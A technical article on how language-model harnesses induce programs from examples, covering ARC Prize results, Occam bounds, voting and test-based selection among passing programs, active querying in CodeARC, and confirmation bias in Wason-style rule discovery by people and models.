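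In the private results reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. The like-for-like improvement in one year was from 24.03% to 91.25%.

According to NVIDIA, long chains of reasoning, tool use and agents did not fit within the contest's time limit in 2025. NVARC did its heavy reasoning beforehand to produce artificial puzzles for training, then trained its model further on each new task. A year later, Frieder could run agents during the contest. Better open models, heavy compression and a larger field of entrants probably all contributed to the change.

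The table collects the main scores so far. Each "public" set consists of published tasks, which a model may have seen in training.

| System | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, GPT-4o, 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, 100 public | 50% |
| Berman, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ARC-AGI-1, leaderboard | 53.6% |
| SOAR, five open models, 2025 | ARC-AGI-1, 400 public | 52% |
| NVARC, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03% |
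| GPT-5.5 with repair and execution trees, 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, 120 public | 98.33% |
| Frieder, open model with agents, 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, leaderboard | 87.22% |
| Chen, 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% |

Cost fell along with the errors. NVARC spent $0.20 per task. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the limit for contest systems as $50 for 120 tasks, or about $0.42 per task. That is a small fraction of the cost of Greenblatt's run on easier puzzles.

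### What an outer search adds to a reasoning model

A reasoning model can propose a rule, check it against the examples and reject it before answering. Chollet and colleagues regard a long chain of reasoning as itself a refinement loop. Gemini 3 Pro and the more thorough Gemini 3 Deep Think both solved one ARC-AGI-1 task, but Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think used 138,000. Deep Think may have used a large share of its tokens to explore and check alternatives that the task did not need.

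This internal search can replace much of the sampling. In tests by Pourcel and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 38.25% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks with one program per task, and o3-mini solved 33%. Qwen2.5 72B, which is not a reasoning model, solved 25.62% with 6,000 programs per task. Greenblatt later judged that OpenAI's o3 matched paid crowd workers on unpublished ARC-AGI-1 tasks at about $20 a task, without sampling thousands of separate programs.

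Those comparisons change the model as well as the method. Running the same model with and without an outer harness gives more useful evidence. Chollet and colleagues verified such a test of a refinement harness from the company Poetiq. Symbolica (2026), another company, published results for its own harness, Agentica. An agent in Agentica can work in Python and hand parts of a problem to other agents. The agents can then pursue several hypotheses in parallel, each with only the information it needs. Both tests used ARC-AGI-2.

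| Model | Harness | Score alone | Score with harness | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Agentica | 28.15% | 49.58% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Poetiq | 31% | 54% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high reasoning | Agentica | 59.81% | 70.27% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agentica | 79.03% | 85.28% | 30% |

The last column divides the gain in points by the percentage of tasks the model failed alone. It shows that the harness removed between a quarter and a third of the failures in each case. The gain in points was much smaller for the stronger models, but they had fewer failures to remove, so this doesn't necessarily mean the harness is becoming redundant. Symbolica's figures deserve some caution because they cover the public tasks and come from the company that makes the harness. In at least one exception to the pattern, repair with execution trees removed almost nine tenths of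 GPT-5.5's failures.

Unlike internal reasoning alone, an outer search can run the program, start again with an empty context and compare answers from several independent attempts. But internal reasoning lets the model drop a bad idea after a sentence instead of writing and running a whole program.

Poetiq's harness raised the cost of running Gemini 3 Pro from $0.81 to $31 a task. Over 100 tasks, the model alone solved 31, at about $2.60 each. With the harness, it solved 23 more for an extra $3,019, or about $131 per additional solution. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at roughly $60 a task.

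The comparison also doesn't test whether a vote among independent runs might achieve some of the same gain without any refinement. It uses the same model but not the same budget, and $31 would pay for 38 independent runs of Gemini 3 Pro. SOAR's first two columns show that, for older models, repairing programs works better than sampling new ones when the total number of programs is equal. A reasoning model has already corrected some of its errors before it answers, so the advantage of repair could be smaller.

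A sensible approach with a reasoning model is to ask for one program, run it on the given examples, and start a larger search only if the program fails or a second independent attempt gives a different output for the held-out input. This leaves most of the compute for the tasks that need it. Chollet and colleagues expect model providers to eventually build general-purpose refinement into their systems, but they expect task-specific harnesses to keep an advantage where the user has specialised knowledge or a reliable way to check an answer.

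## Choosing among programs that pass every example

A long search can find many programs that pass every example but give different outputs for the held-out input. Passing is still evidence that a program is right. The strength of that evidence depends on how easily a wrong program could have passed and how plausible each rule was to begin with.

### Grue emeralds and the prior

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how little a perfect fit can prove. An object is grue if it is green and observed before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for the first emerald dug up after that date. The program from the first section that removes the smallest number from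 every list except [3, 3, 9] has the same structure.

Which rule looks simpler depends on the language it is written in, and the examples don't determine which language to use. In English, "grue" looks more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date (green before it, blue after it). But suppose a language's basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen", which means blue before the date and green after it. Its speakers would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen after it, so "green" would look more complicated to them.

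Bayes' rule, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues used to score hypotheses, shows exactly what the examples do settle. Chan and Cotterell treat programs as deterministic, so a program either fits an example or does not. After the examples D, the probability of a program f that fits them all is

p(f | D) = p(f) / (the sum of p(g) over every program g that fits D)

and the probability of any other program is zero. Suppose that in the list puzzle the prior is 4% for "remove the smallest number", 3% for "keep numbers of at least 5", 2% for "delete the second item" and 1% for "keep numbers greater than 2", and that the two examples rule out almost everything else. They also rule out "keep numbers of at least 5". The other three rules now share the whole probability, with 57%, 29% and 14%. Their ratio is still 4 to 2 to 1, as it was before anyone saw an example. Examples delete rules, and the prior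 alone ranks the ones that are left.

### What a pass is worth

A rule that is wrong on 20% of inputs has a 51% chance (0.8³) of passing three random examples and a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of passing eight. The table gives the same calculation for other error rates.

| Share of inputs the rule gets wrong | Chance of passing 3 examples | Chance of passing 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.51 | 0.17 |
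| 50% | 0.13 | 0.004 |
| 90% | 0.001 | 0.00000001 |

To judge a program that has passed, a user also needs to know how rare right programs are among the candidates. If a share r of candidates is right, and a wrong one passes with probability q, then

probability that a passing program is right = r / (r + (1 − r)q)

Suppose a wrong program has probability q = 0.001 of passing every example. If one candidate in 100 is right, a passing program is right with probability 91%. If one in 10,000 is right, the probability drops to 9%. The check is equally strict in both cases, but on the harder task right candidates are so rare that the wrong ones that pass outnumber them. A passing program is therefore less likely to be right on tasks where the model rarely writes a correct one.

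This formula doesn't include the number of programs searched, but that number affects whether the harness will have to choose. If wrong candidates are independent, at least one wrong program passes in 6% of searches of 64 programs and in over 99.9% of searches of 8,000, which is about the number Greenblatt used. On both tasks, 8,000 candidates include on average eight wrong programs that pass, along with 0.8 right ones on the harder task and 80 on the easier one.

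Programs sampled from one model are not independent, because the model repeats itself. Wrong programs that pass therefore tend to come in batches, so one search may produce none while another produces dozens of copies of the same wrong rule. The value of q also depends on the task. A program can match a yes-or-no output by luck half the time, but it will almost never match a 900-cell grid that way. On ARC, a wrong program that passes usually implements a rule closely related to the intended one. Repair also raises q, because the model keeps adjusting the program until it passes.

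### The Occam bound

Chan and Cotterell also give a guarantee that does not require r or q. Draw N random examples. With probability at least 1 − d, every program that passes them all has an error rate of at most

(ln(1/p) + ln(1/d)) / N

Here p is the program's prior probability and d is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. This is called an Occam bound, after Occam's razor, because the limit is lower for programs with a higher prior, which are usually simpler.

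The proof starts with a program whose error rate is ε. It passes N random examples with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN). If ε equals the bound, e^(−εN) equals p × d, where p is the program's prior. The priors of all programs add up to at most 1, so the chance that any program with an error rate above its bound passes is at most d.

Because this sum covers every possible program, the number that the harness tried makes no difference. Instead, the limit rises as p, the program's prior probability, falls. Consider a program of five operations in a language with 16 operations. If all such programs are equally likely, p is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. With d = 0.05, the top of the fraction is 13.9 + 3.0 = 16.9. With four examples, the limit is 4.2, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. It takes 17 examples to bring the limit below 1 and about 340 to bring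 it down to 5%. With four examples, the limit is below 1 only for a program with a prior of at least 37%.

In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) apply a version of this limit to a search that tries all programs in order of length. For a program of L symbols from an alphabet of size A, the limit with N examples is (L ln A + ln(2L²/d)) / N. Even for a program of ten ordinary keyboard characters, a 5% limit would require about 1,100 examples, and the search might have to try 1.2 × 10²¹ strings to find the program.

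Their own method avoids both problems by holding some examples back. A language model sees part of a set of 200 labelled examples and proposes programs, and the harness picks the one with the fewest errors on the rest. The method often found the exact rule for tasks such as recognising prime numbers. It is efficient under the Occam bound because the harness only has to choose among the proposed programs. With 64 proposals, p is 1/64 instead of one in a million, so a program that gets about 145 held-back examples right has the same 5% guarantee. Someone with hundreds of examples should probably use this method before those below, but with only three, holding one back leaves just two from which to infer the rule.

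### Why well-chosen examples can do better

The Occam bound assumes random examples, but people usually pick examples to make a rule clear. Suppose the rule is "keep numbers greater than 42" and all numbers are between 0 and 99. Only a list containing 43 can rule out the threshold 43. A random number has a 1 in 100 chance of being 43, so this takes about 20 random lists of five numbers on average. A teacher can rule out every threshold except 42 with a single example that turns [42, 43] into [43].

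The same example also fits "delete the first item" and "remove the smallest number". It identifies the rule only for a learner who already knows the rule is a threshold, so a good teacher has to anticipate which other rules the learner might consider. In the list puzzle, someone who meant "remove the smallest number" should have put that number somewhere other than second place in at least one example.

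Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, automated this kind of teaching when they generated ARC-style tasks from 12,000 rules. For most of these rules, each task has six input-output pairs, five as given examples and one as the test. The generator lists up to eight rules that behave most like the intended one, then adds every rule whose code differs from the intended rule's in a single place. It accepts the task only if each of these rivals is wrong on at least two of the six pairs, so that even if one of those pairs is the test, a given example still refutes the rival. Twelve shortcut programs must also fail, including ones that return the input unchanged, look up colours in a table or copy an output from the examples.

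About 30% of the rules that reached this stage never produced an acceptable task. Even for the others, the examples rule out only the rival rules on the list, so a solver that searches in Python can still find an unlisted rule that fits every example.

### Picking the shortest program

Choosing the shortest passing program is the oldest way to apply a prior. It works well against lookup tables and special exceptions, which usually need extra code. It is much less reliable when several rules are all fairly short, as these Python expressions for the list puzzle show:

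| Rule | Expression for a list x | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the second item | `x[:1]+x[2:]` | 11 |
| Keep numbers greater than 2 | `[v for v in x if v>2]` | 21 |
| Remove the smallest number | `[v for v in x if v!=min(x)]` | 27 |

The shortest program deletes the second item. In a language with a built-in operation for removing the smallest number, the order of lengths could easily be reversed, which is Goodman's point about "grue" again. Differences in length are also a poor guide to confidence. If every extra character divided the prior by 128, the number of characters in the standard ASCII set, "delete the second item" would be about 5 × 10³³ times as plausible as "remove the smallest number", which is too large a ratio to believe.

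A preference for simplicity can also favour the mistakes that solvers make. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) started with a correct program for each ARC-AGI-1 task and had a language model edit a few lines until the program reproduced a wrong answer that a person had given. This worked for about half of the wrong answers they studied. On the public training tasks, the edited programs were on average 19.1% shorter than the correct ones, compared with 5.2% when the same procedure was used to reproduce correct answers. Programs that reproduced language models' errors were also shorter than programs edited to reproduce correct answers, by 11.9% for Qwen3.5-27B and 29.3% for GPT-OSS-120B at its lowest reasoning setting.

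In one of these tasks, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. The most frequent wrong answer came from colouring the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. If the task had included only those two, a program using the wrong rule would have passed, and it would probably have been shorter than the correct one because it doesn't need to compare the shapes.

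Only 1.7% of the human errors that LeGris and colleagues could reproduce came from programs that fit every given example. For Qwen3.5-27B, on a smaller set of 56 tasks, the figure was 6.7%. The study shows that solvers tend to oversimplify, but because most of the programs behind wrong answers fail at least one example, it does not directly test the choice of the shortest passing program.

### Voting on outputs

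Greenblatt's harness chose among its passing programs by majority vote on their outputs, ignoring the code. This works if the right programs give the same output while the wrong ones differ from one another. On the easier task above, 80 right programs would outvote eight wrong ones. On the harder task, a single right program would lose if two wrong ones gave the same output.

Suppose a model produces ten passing programs for the list puzzle: five that keep numbers greater than 2, four that remove the smallest number and one that deletes the second item. For [6, 3, 1], the output [6, 3] wins with nine votes because two different rules give it. For [1, 6, 2, 7], the threshold rule's output, [6, 7], wins with five votes, but it is wrong if the setter meant "remove the smallest number". Drawing more samples won't correct this if the model tends to write threshold rules, because the wrong majority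 will only become more stable.

Some systems also count votes from programs that fail some of the examples. Pourcel and colleagues weight each output by the number of programs that produced it plus 1,000 times those programs' average accuracy on the given examples. With three examples, an output from a single program that passes them all has a weight of 1,001, and 335 programs that each pass only two would have to agree on a different output to outweigh it. When all the programs pass every example, the accuracy term is the same for every output, so only the number of votes matters.

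When there are many inputs, the harness can compare programs on all of them. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (Launer, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gave each program a point every time its output matched another program's output on the same input, and chose the program with the most points. The paper tested this on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest programming problems, with 64 programs per problem from the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct. An average program solved 30.8% of the problems, the chosen program solved 41.2%, and at least one of the 64 was right on 48.9%. Voting achieved more than half of the possible gain over an average program, though it had an advantage because it used the benchmark's own test inputs.

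Giving points for partial agreement is better than requiring two programs to match everywhere. Two programs that agree on 90% of inputs have only a 12% chance of agreeing on all 20 randomly chosen inputs, so a strict comparison would usually put them in separate groups. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) proves that the partial measure always has a higher signal-to-noise ratio, and reports that it selected better programs in experiments with seven open models. The two methods give the same result when there is only one held-out input, as in many ARC tasks.

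Launer and colleagues found substantial agreement even among incorrect programs, so the assumption that wrong programs give different answers is often false. When they trained the model to match the majority answer among its own programs, the programs' average accuracy rose from 30.8% to as much as 36.9%, but the model produced at least one correct program in 64 attempts on a smaller share of problems. They suggest that the training rewarded shared mistakes.

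### Tests written by a language model

A language model can also write extra tests, each consisting of an input and the output it expects. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, developed a way to use such tests even though some of them will be wrong:

1. A model writes many programs and, separately, many tests for the same problem.
2. The harness runs every program on every test.
3. It groups together programs that pass exactly the same tests.
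4. It multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, and picks a program from the group with the highest score.

In one problem, a function had to check whether all numbers in a list were below a threshold. One group contained 61 correct programs, which passed 218 tests. A second group contained 30 programs that mishandled numbers equal to the threshold but passed 226 tests, because some tests contained the same mistake. Multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests passed gave scores of 13,298 and 6,780, so CodeT chose a correct program even though it passed fewer tests.

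Choosing among 100 programs per problem from OpenAI's code-davinci-002, CodeT reached 65.8% accuracy on HumanEval, compared with 47.0% for picking a program at random. Grouping the programs by output alone and picking one from the largest group reached 55.1%. Four weaker models scored 1.8 to 11 points higher on HumanEval when code-davinci-002 wrote their tests than when they wrote their own.

CodeT assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently and that wrong programs rarely pass the same tests. With another OpenAI model, CodeT had a correct program to choose from but didn't rank it first on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, mostly because the model had misunderstood the description. In one problem, the task depended on the sum of the first and last values in a list, but a group of four programs that added up the whole list outranked three that added only those two values.

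Misunderstandings are probably a bigger problem in program induction, where the model has no written description and must guess the rule before it can write a test. If it guesses that the rule in the list puzzle is to keep numbers greater than 2, it will write a test in which [1, 6, 2, 7] should give [6, 7]. This test counts against the programs that remove the smallest number.

The harness should at least leave the code out of the prompt for tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs from five models and had the models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code detected 14% of the faults, and tests written independently detected 25%. The researchers had deliberately kept faults that were hard to find.

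Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared their method with others, including voting and generated tests, in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*. They had seven models write ten programs per problem. Their method first removes programs that fail the examples in the problem statement. It then uses a constraint solver to look for an input on which two programs give different outputs. It groups programs together if the solver finds no such input within a time limit, and picks one from the largest group. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over the seven models. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with many more hidden tests.

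| Selection method | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random program | 75.4 | 56.5 |
| The model picks its best program | 76.1 | 56.9 |
| CodeT | 79.3 | 61.1 |
| Filter by examples, then largest group | 82.6 | 64.7 |
| Perfect selection | 87.3 | 70.4 |

Much of the lead came from the filter. Without it, the last method dropped by 4.4 points on HumanEval+ and 4.0 on LiveCodeBench, which would put it slightly behind CodeT. The filter also roughly halved the number of problems on which most of the largest group was wrong. In program induction, every candidate has already passed this filter, so grouping may add less than the table suggests.

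### Consistency under transformed inputs

Another method changes the task so that the answer should change predictably. For example, rotating every grid in an ARC task by 90 degrees also rotates the correct output. Nguyen and Trinh describe how the ARChitects, a team in the 2024 ARC competition, used this to rank output grids. The team's model estimated each candidate output's probability in several transformed versions of the task, and the harness ranked outputs higher if they were probable across the versions. The full system scored 53.5% on the private set of ARC-AGI-1, which also reflects its training and search.

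A harness can test an answer by rotating every grid in the task and having the model write a new program from scratch. It then runs that program on the rotated held-out input and rotates the output back. If the result matches the original answer, that answer is less likely to depend on how the model happened to read the grid. The test is fair for any rule, even one that involves direction, because "objects fall to the bottom" becomes "objects fall to the left" or "to the right" in the rotated task. It won't catch a mistake that the model makes in every orientation.

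Running the same program on the transformed inputs and expecting the same behaviour is riskier. Adding 10 to every number in [5, 2, 8] gives [15, 12, 18]. "Remove the smallest number" passes the test by returning [15, 18], while "keep numbers greater than 2" fails because it returns all three numbers. If the person who set the task intended the threshold rule, the test has rejected the right program. Similarly, the correct program for falling objects would fail on rotated grids. Such a test is useful only when the user knows that the rule should ignore the change, and that knowledge is another form of prior.

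### Test-time transduction

The last method has a language model judge the programs' outputs. SYNTRA, the system in *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, needs the held-out inputs but not their correct outputs. It works in five steps:

1. The harness runs every passing program on all the held-out inputs and merges programs that give the same outputs.
2. For each input, it works out how many of the remaining candidates it could eliminate in the worst case, and picks the input with the highest number.
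3. A language model sees the given examples, that input and the candidates' outputs for it, and predicts the right one.
4. The harness deletes every candidate that gives a different output.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until one candidate is left.

The three general rules in the list puzzle produce only two different outputs for the input [6, 3, 1], so an answer might eliminate just one rule. They produce three for [1, 6, 2, 7], so any answer eliminates two. SYNTRA would select the second input and finish after one prediction.

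The main experiments included only tasks for which the pool contained both right and wrong candidates. Each task had one given example, and GPT-4.1 made the predictions. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which every held-out output was right.

| Test set | Random passing program | Direct prediction | SYNTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playgol text editing (119 tasks) | 66.6 | 85.7 | 93.3 |
| MBPP+ Python problems (149 tasks) | 70.6 | 59.7 | 85.9 |
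| 1D-ARC (124 tasks) | 24.0 | 41.9 | 71.8 |

SYNTRA also needed far fewer predictions than direct prediction, 164 on MBPP+ compared with 1,490. The experiments did not include a majority vote, but one result suggests that one would have done fairly well on the text-editing tasks. Picking a random program was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for picking at random from the distinct sets of outputs, so right answers were evidently more common in the pool than wrong ones.

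SYNTRA can only choose among programs that have already been generated. On the full test sets, where the pool need not contain a correct program, it raised accuracy from 78.1% to 83.7% on Playgol and from 71.4% to 74.0% on MBPP+ when the programs came from Mixture of Concepts. The gain on 1D-ARC was much larger, from 16.7% to 49.4%. SYNTRA also depends on a capable predictor, because a single wrong prediction permanently eliminates the correct program. With GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4.1, its score on the selected MBPP+ tasks was 73.2%, barely above a random choice.

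### Combining the methods

A harness can start by running all passing programs on the held-out input. If they all give the same output, no choice is needed for that input, although the programs may still follow different rules. If they disagree, a vote takes very little extra compute and is a reasonable default when one output has a large majority. When the vote is close, or when most of the programs are near-copies of each other, it makes sense to use a stronger, more expensive model to examine the alternatives.

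Giving a judge more than the code may be worth the extra compute. In the comparison by Cho and colleagues, small models were hardly better than chance at picking the best of their own programs. In Land's system for ARC-AGI-2, a model given the full reasoning behind each candidate answer solved seven more held-out inputs than a majority vote did, and the right answer was in the minority for all seven.

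One of Land's puzzles shows how to handle ambiguous examples. The candidates stamped a pattern onto the grid in the same way but differed at the edge, which the examples never showed. Two answers were allowed, so the judge submitted one for each interpretation instead of two versions of the more popular one. When only one answer is allowed, no selection method can reliably settle such a question. Menet and colleagues prove a similar limit for execution feedback, no amount of which can make up for an ambiguous task description. In such cases, the harness needs new information, such as the correct output for an input on which the leading programs differ.

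## Asking for an example that separates rival rules

Sometimes a harness can choose an input and ask for its correct output. A spreadsheet user can type the answer, and someone trying to reproduce a piece of software without seeing its code can run it. How much the answer helps depends on the input. Three of the rules for the list puzzle make these predictions:

| Rule | Output for [6, 1, 5] | Output for [6, 3, 1] | Output for [3, 6, 1, 2] |
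|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the smallest number | [6, 5] | [6, 3] | [3, 6, 2] |
| Keep numbers greater than 2 | [6, 5] | [6, 3] | [3, 6] |
| Delete the second item | [6, 5] | [6, 1] | [3, 1, 2] |

Asking about [6, 1, 5] doesn't help choose between the three rules, because they all predict [6, 5]. Asking about [6, 3, 1] can separate "delete the second item" from the other two, and [3, 6, 1, 2] separates all three.

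The usual measure of this is the bit, which is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If each rule predicts exactly one output per input, the expected information from asking about an input x is

I(x) = −(the sum of p(y | x) × log₂ p(y | x) over every predicted output y)

where p(y | x) is the total probability of the rules that predict y. If the three rules are equally likely, the inputs in the table are worth 0, 0.92 and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The calculation covers only the rules the harness already has. If the answer for [3, 6, 1, 2] turned out to be [6, 1, 2], it would refute all three, and the harness would need new hypotheses.

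### How models did on CodeARC

In CodeARC, the solver starts with ten examples of a hidden function, can ask for up to 20 more, and can submit two programs to a tool that looks for counterexamples. Wei and colleagues made one version of the benchmark with the functions' real names and another without them, because a name such as "is_palindrome" reveals the rule. The table shows some of the 18 models they tested, all from early 2025 or earlier.

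| Model | Solved, names hidden | Solved, names shown | Examples seen, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 52.7% | 59.5% | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% | 49.8% | 20.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.8% | 39.0% | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o | 28.7% | 37.8% | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.7% | 19.3% | 28.6 |

The ten starting examples often fit more than one rule. Across both versions, o3-mini's first program passed all ten examples on 67.6% of the functions but passed the testing tool on only 38.9%. About 42% of the programs that passed the ten examples were therefore false positives.

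The models' own questions helped only modestly. When Wei and colleagues allowed ten examples in total, which left no room for questions, o3-mini still solved 51.3% of the functions, compared with 56.1% when it could see 30. o1-mini solved 43.7% with ten and 50.5% with 30. Allowing more submissions to the testing tool also raised scores. The tool's counterexamples show inputs on which the program is wrong, so the solver doesn't have to guess which input would be informative. However, the tool needs the correct program to find a counterexample, and a spreadsheet user doesn't have that program.

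A counterexample can also concern a detail that few people would count as part of the rule. One hidden function checked whether all the items in a list were different. The model's first program compared the items in pairs. The testing tool rejected it because the hidden function crashed on certain types of item but the model's program did not. The model then switched to the method that crashes on those types, and its program passed.

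### Calculating which question to ask

In CodeARC, the model decides what to ask. Chan and Cotterell have the harness work it out instead:

1. The harness collects 64 inputs of the kind that matter to the user. In the experiments, a language model wrote them after seeing some examples.
2. The model writes 64 programs based on the given examples. The harness discards those that fail an example and gives each of the others a weight.
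3. The harness runs the programs on the 64 inputs and puts those with identical outputs in the same group.
4. If one group has more than half of the total weight, the harness returns a program from it and stops.
5. Otherwise, it asks for the correct output on whichever of the 64 inputs has the highest I(x).
6. It discards every program that predicted a different output and goes back to step 3. If too few programs are left, the model first writes new ones, with the new example in its prompt.

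All passing programs start with equal weight. The weights matter once the model writes replacements, because the longer prompt changes which programs it tends to produce. If the longer prompt makes a program four times as likely as the original prompt did, that program gets a quarter of the weight it would otherwise have. This stops a rule from gaining support just because the longer prompt makes the model repeat it more often.

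Of the ten passing programs from the previous section, five keep numbers greater than 2, four remove the smallest number and one deletes the second item. No group has more than half of the weight, so the harness requests the correct output for [3, 6, 1, 2]. If the answer is [3, 6, 2], only the four programs that remove the smallest number match, and the harness returns one of them. If six of the ten programs had kept numbers greater than 2, the harness would have returned that rule without requesting another example.

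Chan and Cotterell prove a limit on the number of questions. Let p be the right group's share of the weight at the start, and suppose that p is at most one half and that every answer carries at least γ bits, whatever it turns out to be. The number of questions T then satisfies

T ≤ ⌊(1/γ) × log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Each answer multiplies the right group's share by at least 2^γ, and the harness stops once the share passes one half. If the right group starts with 1% of the weight and each answer carries at least one bit, its share at least doubles every time, so six questions are enough (0.01 × 2⁶ = 0.64).

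Random examples would be much less efficient, because it takes 59 of them to have a 95% chance of catching a program that is wrong on 5% of inputs. Here the harness can run its candidate programs on all 64 inputs itself, and it asks the user only about inputs where their outputs differ.

The proof also shows that the method returns the wrong group if and only if some group that started with a larger share than the right one agrees with every answer so far. The proof assumes exact probabilities, but in practice the method can also fail because a sample of 64 programs may not contain a correct one. Even a program from the right group has matched the hidden function on only 64 inputs, though the Occam bound limits how often it can be wrong on others.

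### What the questions added

The table compares this algorithm with CodeARC's original method, in which the model acts as an agent and chooses its own questions. Both started with ten examples, and the function names were hidden.

| Model | Solved by agent | Solved by algorithm | Examples seen by agent | Examples seen by algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.5% | 17.6% | 27.6 | 25.1 |
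| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.2% | 27.3% | 26.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.6% | 32.2% | 27.9 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 29.9% | 41.5% | 18.8 | 19.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 11.3% | 33.2% | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| Ministral 8B | 26.4% | 22.6% | 22.9 | 23.7 |

The algorithm improved five of the six models, even though it could test only one program, while the agent could test two and see a counterexample. Ministral 8B did worse with the algorithm, and did so again when it started with one example (falling from 23.9% to 17.0%). Its runs failed in much the same ways as those of Llama 3.1 8B, which the algorithm helped. But Ministral was a far better agent than the other small models, so its score had more room to fall.

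Other experiments, all starting from one example, measured the effect of asking questions separately from the effect of choosing them well. With Qwen2.5 32B, returning a program from the largest group without asking any questions solved 21.7% of the functions. Asking the most informative questions raised this to 33.5%, but asking about random inputs did just as well, at 35.3%. The other models showed a similar pattern. Choosing the best question saved only about one example per function compared with choosing at random. Most of these functions return numbers, strings or lists, and wrong programs probably give different outputs on many inputs, so almost any question can rule them out.

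The algorithm rarely ran out of questions. Depending on the model, 34–63% of runs stopped on a wrong program, and in 13–49% no program in the pool agreed with all the answers. Runs that returned a program had seen fewer than three examples on average, out of a possible 30. The averages for all runs are much higher, apparently because runs that found no suitable program are counted as using all 30. The early stops reflect the models' overconfidence in their favourite rules, described earlier, so a majority is weak evidence that a rule is correct.

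A harness that can ask more questions could therefore require a share larger than one half. That won't help if every program in the pool follows the same wrong rule, because I(x) is then zero for every input. In that case, the harness could ask about a few unusual inputs anyway, or have the model write programs whose outputs differ from the favourite's.

The method takes more computing than the agent, with 32 to 78 model calls per function instead of 5 to 10. Calculating the weights also requires the probability the model assigns to each program, which some commercial services don't reveal. Giving all passing programs equal weight is a reasonable substitute. In Chan and Cotterell's tests, this used more examples but did not significantly change accuracy.

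### Testing only the cases a rule predicts

People often ask uninformative questions too, as the psychologist Peter Wason found in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). He told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. They could propose other triples, learn whether each one fitted, and announce the rule when they felt sure. A typical guess was "even numbers going up by two", which people tested with triples such as 8, 10, 12. These all fitted, because the actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six of the 29 were right on their first announcement.

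*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that people whose first announcement was right tested 1.79 triples that didn't fit their current guess for every one that did, compared with 0.24 for people whose first announcement was wrong.

Testing cases that fit a guess isn't always a mistake, though researchers often call the habit confirmation bias. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, explain when it works, following a 1987 analysis by Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha. If the guess is narrower than the true rule, as in Wason's task, only a triple that doesn't fit the guess can refute it. If the guess is too broad, only a triple that fits it can. For example, if the guess were "even numbers going up by two" and the rule also required every number to be below 100, the triple 200, 202, 204 would refute the guess. When the guess and the rule partly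 overlap, either kind of test can work.

The measure I(x) covers all these cases. If "even numbers going up by two" and "any increasing numbers" are equally likely, asking about 1, 2, 3 gives one bit of information, because those numbers fit only the second rule. Asking about 8, 10, 12 gives none, because they fit both rules. Asking about 6, 4, 2 also gives none, because they fit neither rule, even though the question looks like an attempt to refute the guess.

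### Whether language models share the habit

Language models showed the same habit in early tests. *WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gave models 50 hidden rules about three numbers to work out, with up to 30 tests and a single guess for each rule. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, identified 14 of the rules. Models often settled on a plausible rule and kept testing cases that would confirm it. Some also wasted tests by repeating them. DeepSeek-v2.5 used about 27 tests per rule, nearly ten of them repeats.

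Jhaveri and colleagues ran 80 games with each of eleven models, counting a model with and without reasoning as two. Each game started with a triple that fitted the hidden rule and three others, and lasted up to 45 turns. All eleven models tested more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that didn't. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

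The researchers then tried two prompts adapted from studies of people. One told the model to pick a property of its last triple and test a triple with the opposite property. The other asked it to find two rules, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't. Averaging their results gives these success rates:

| Models | Standard prompt | Test the opposite | Find two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
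| Six with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

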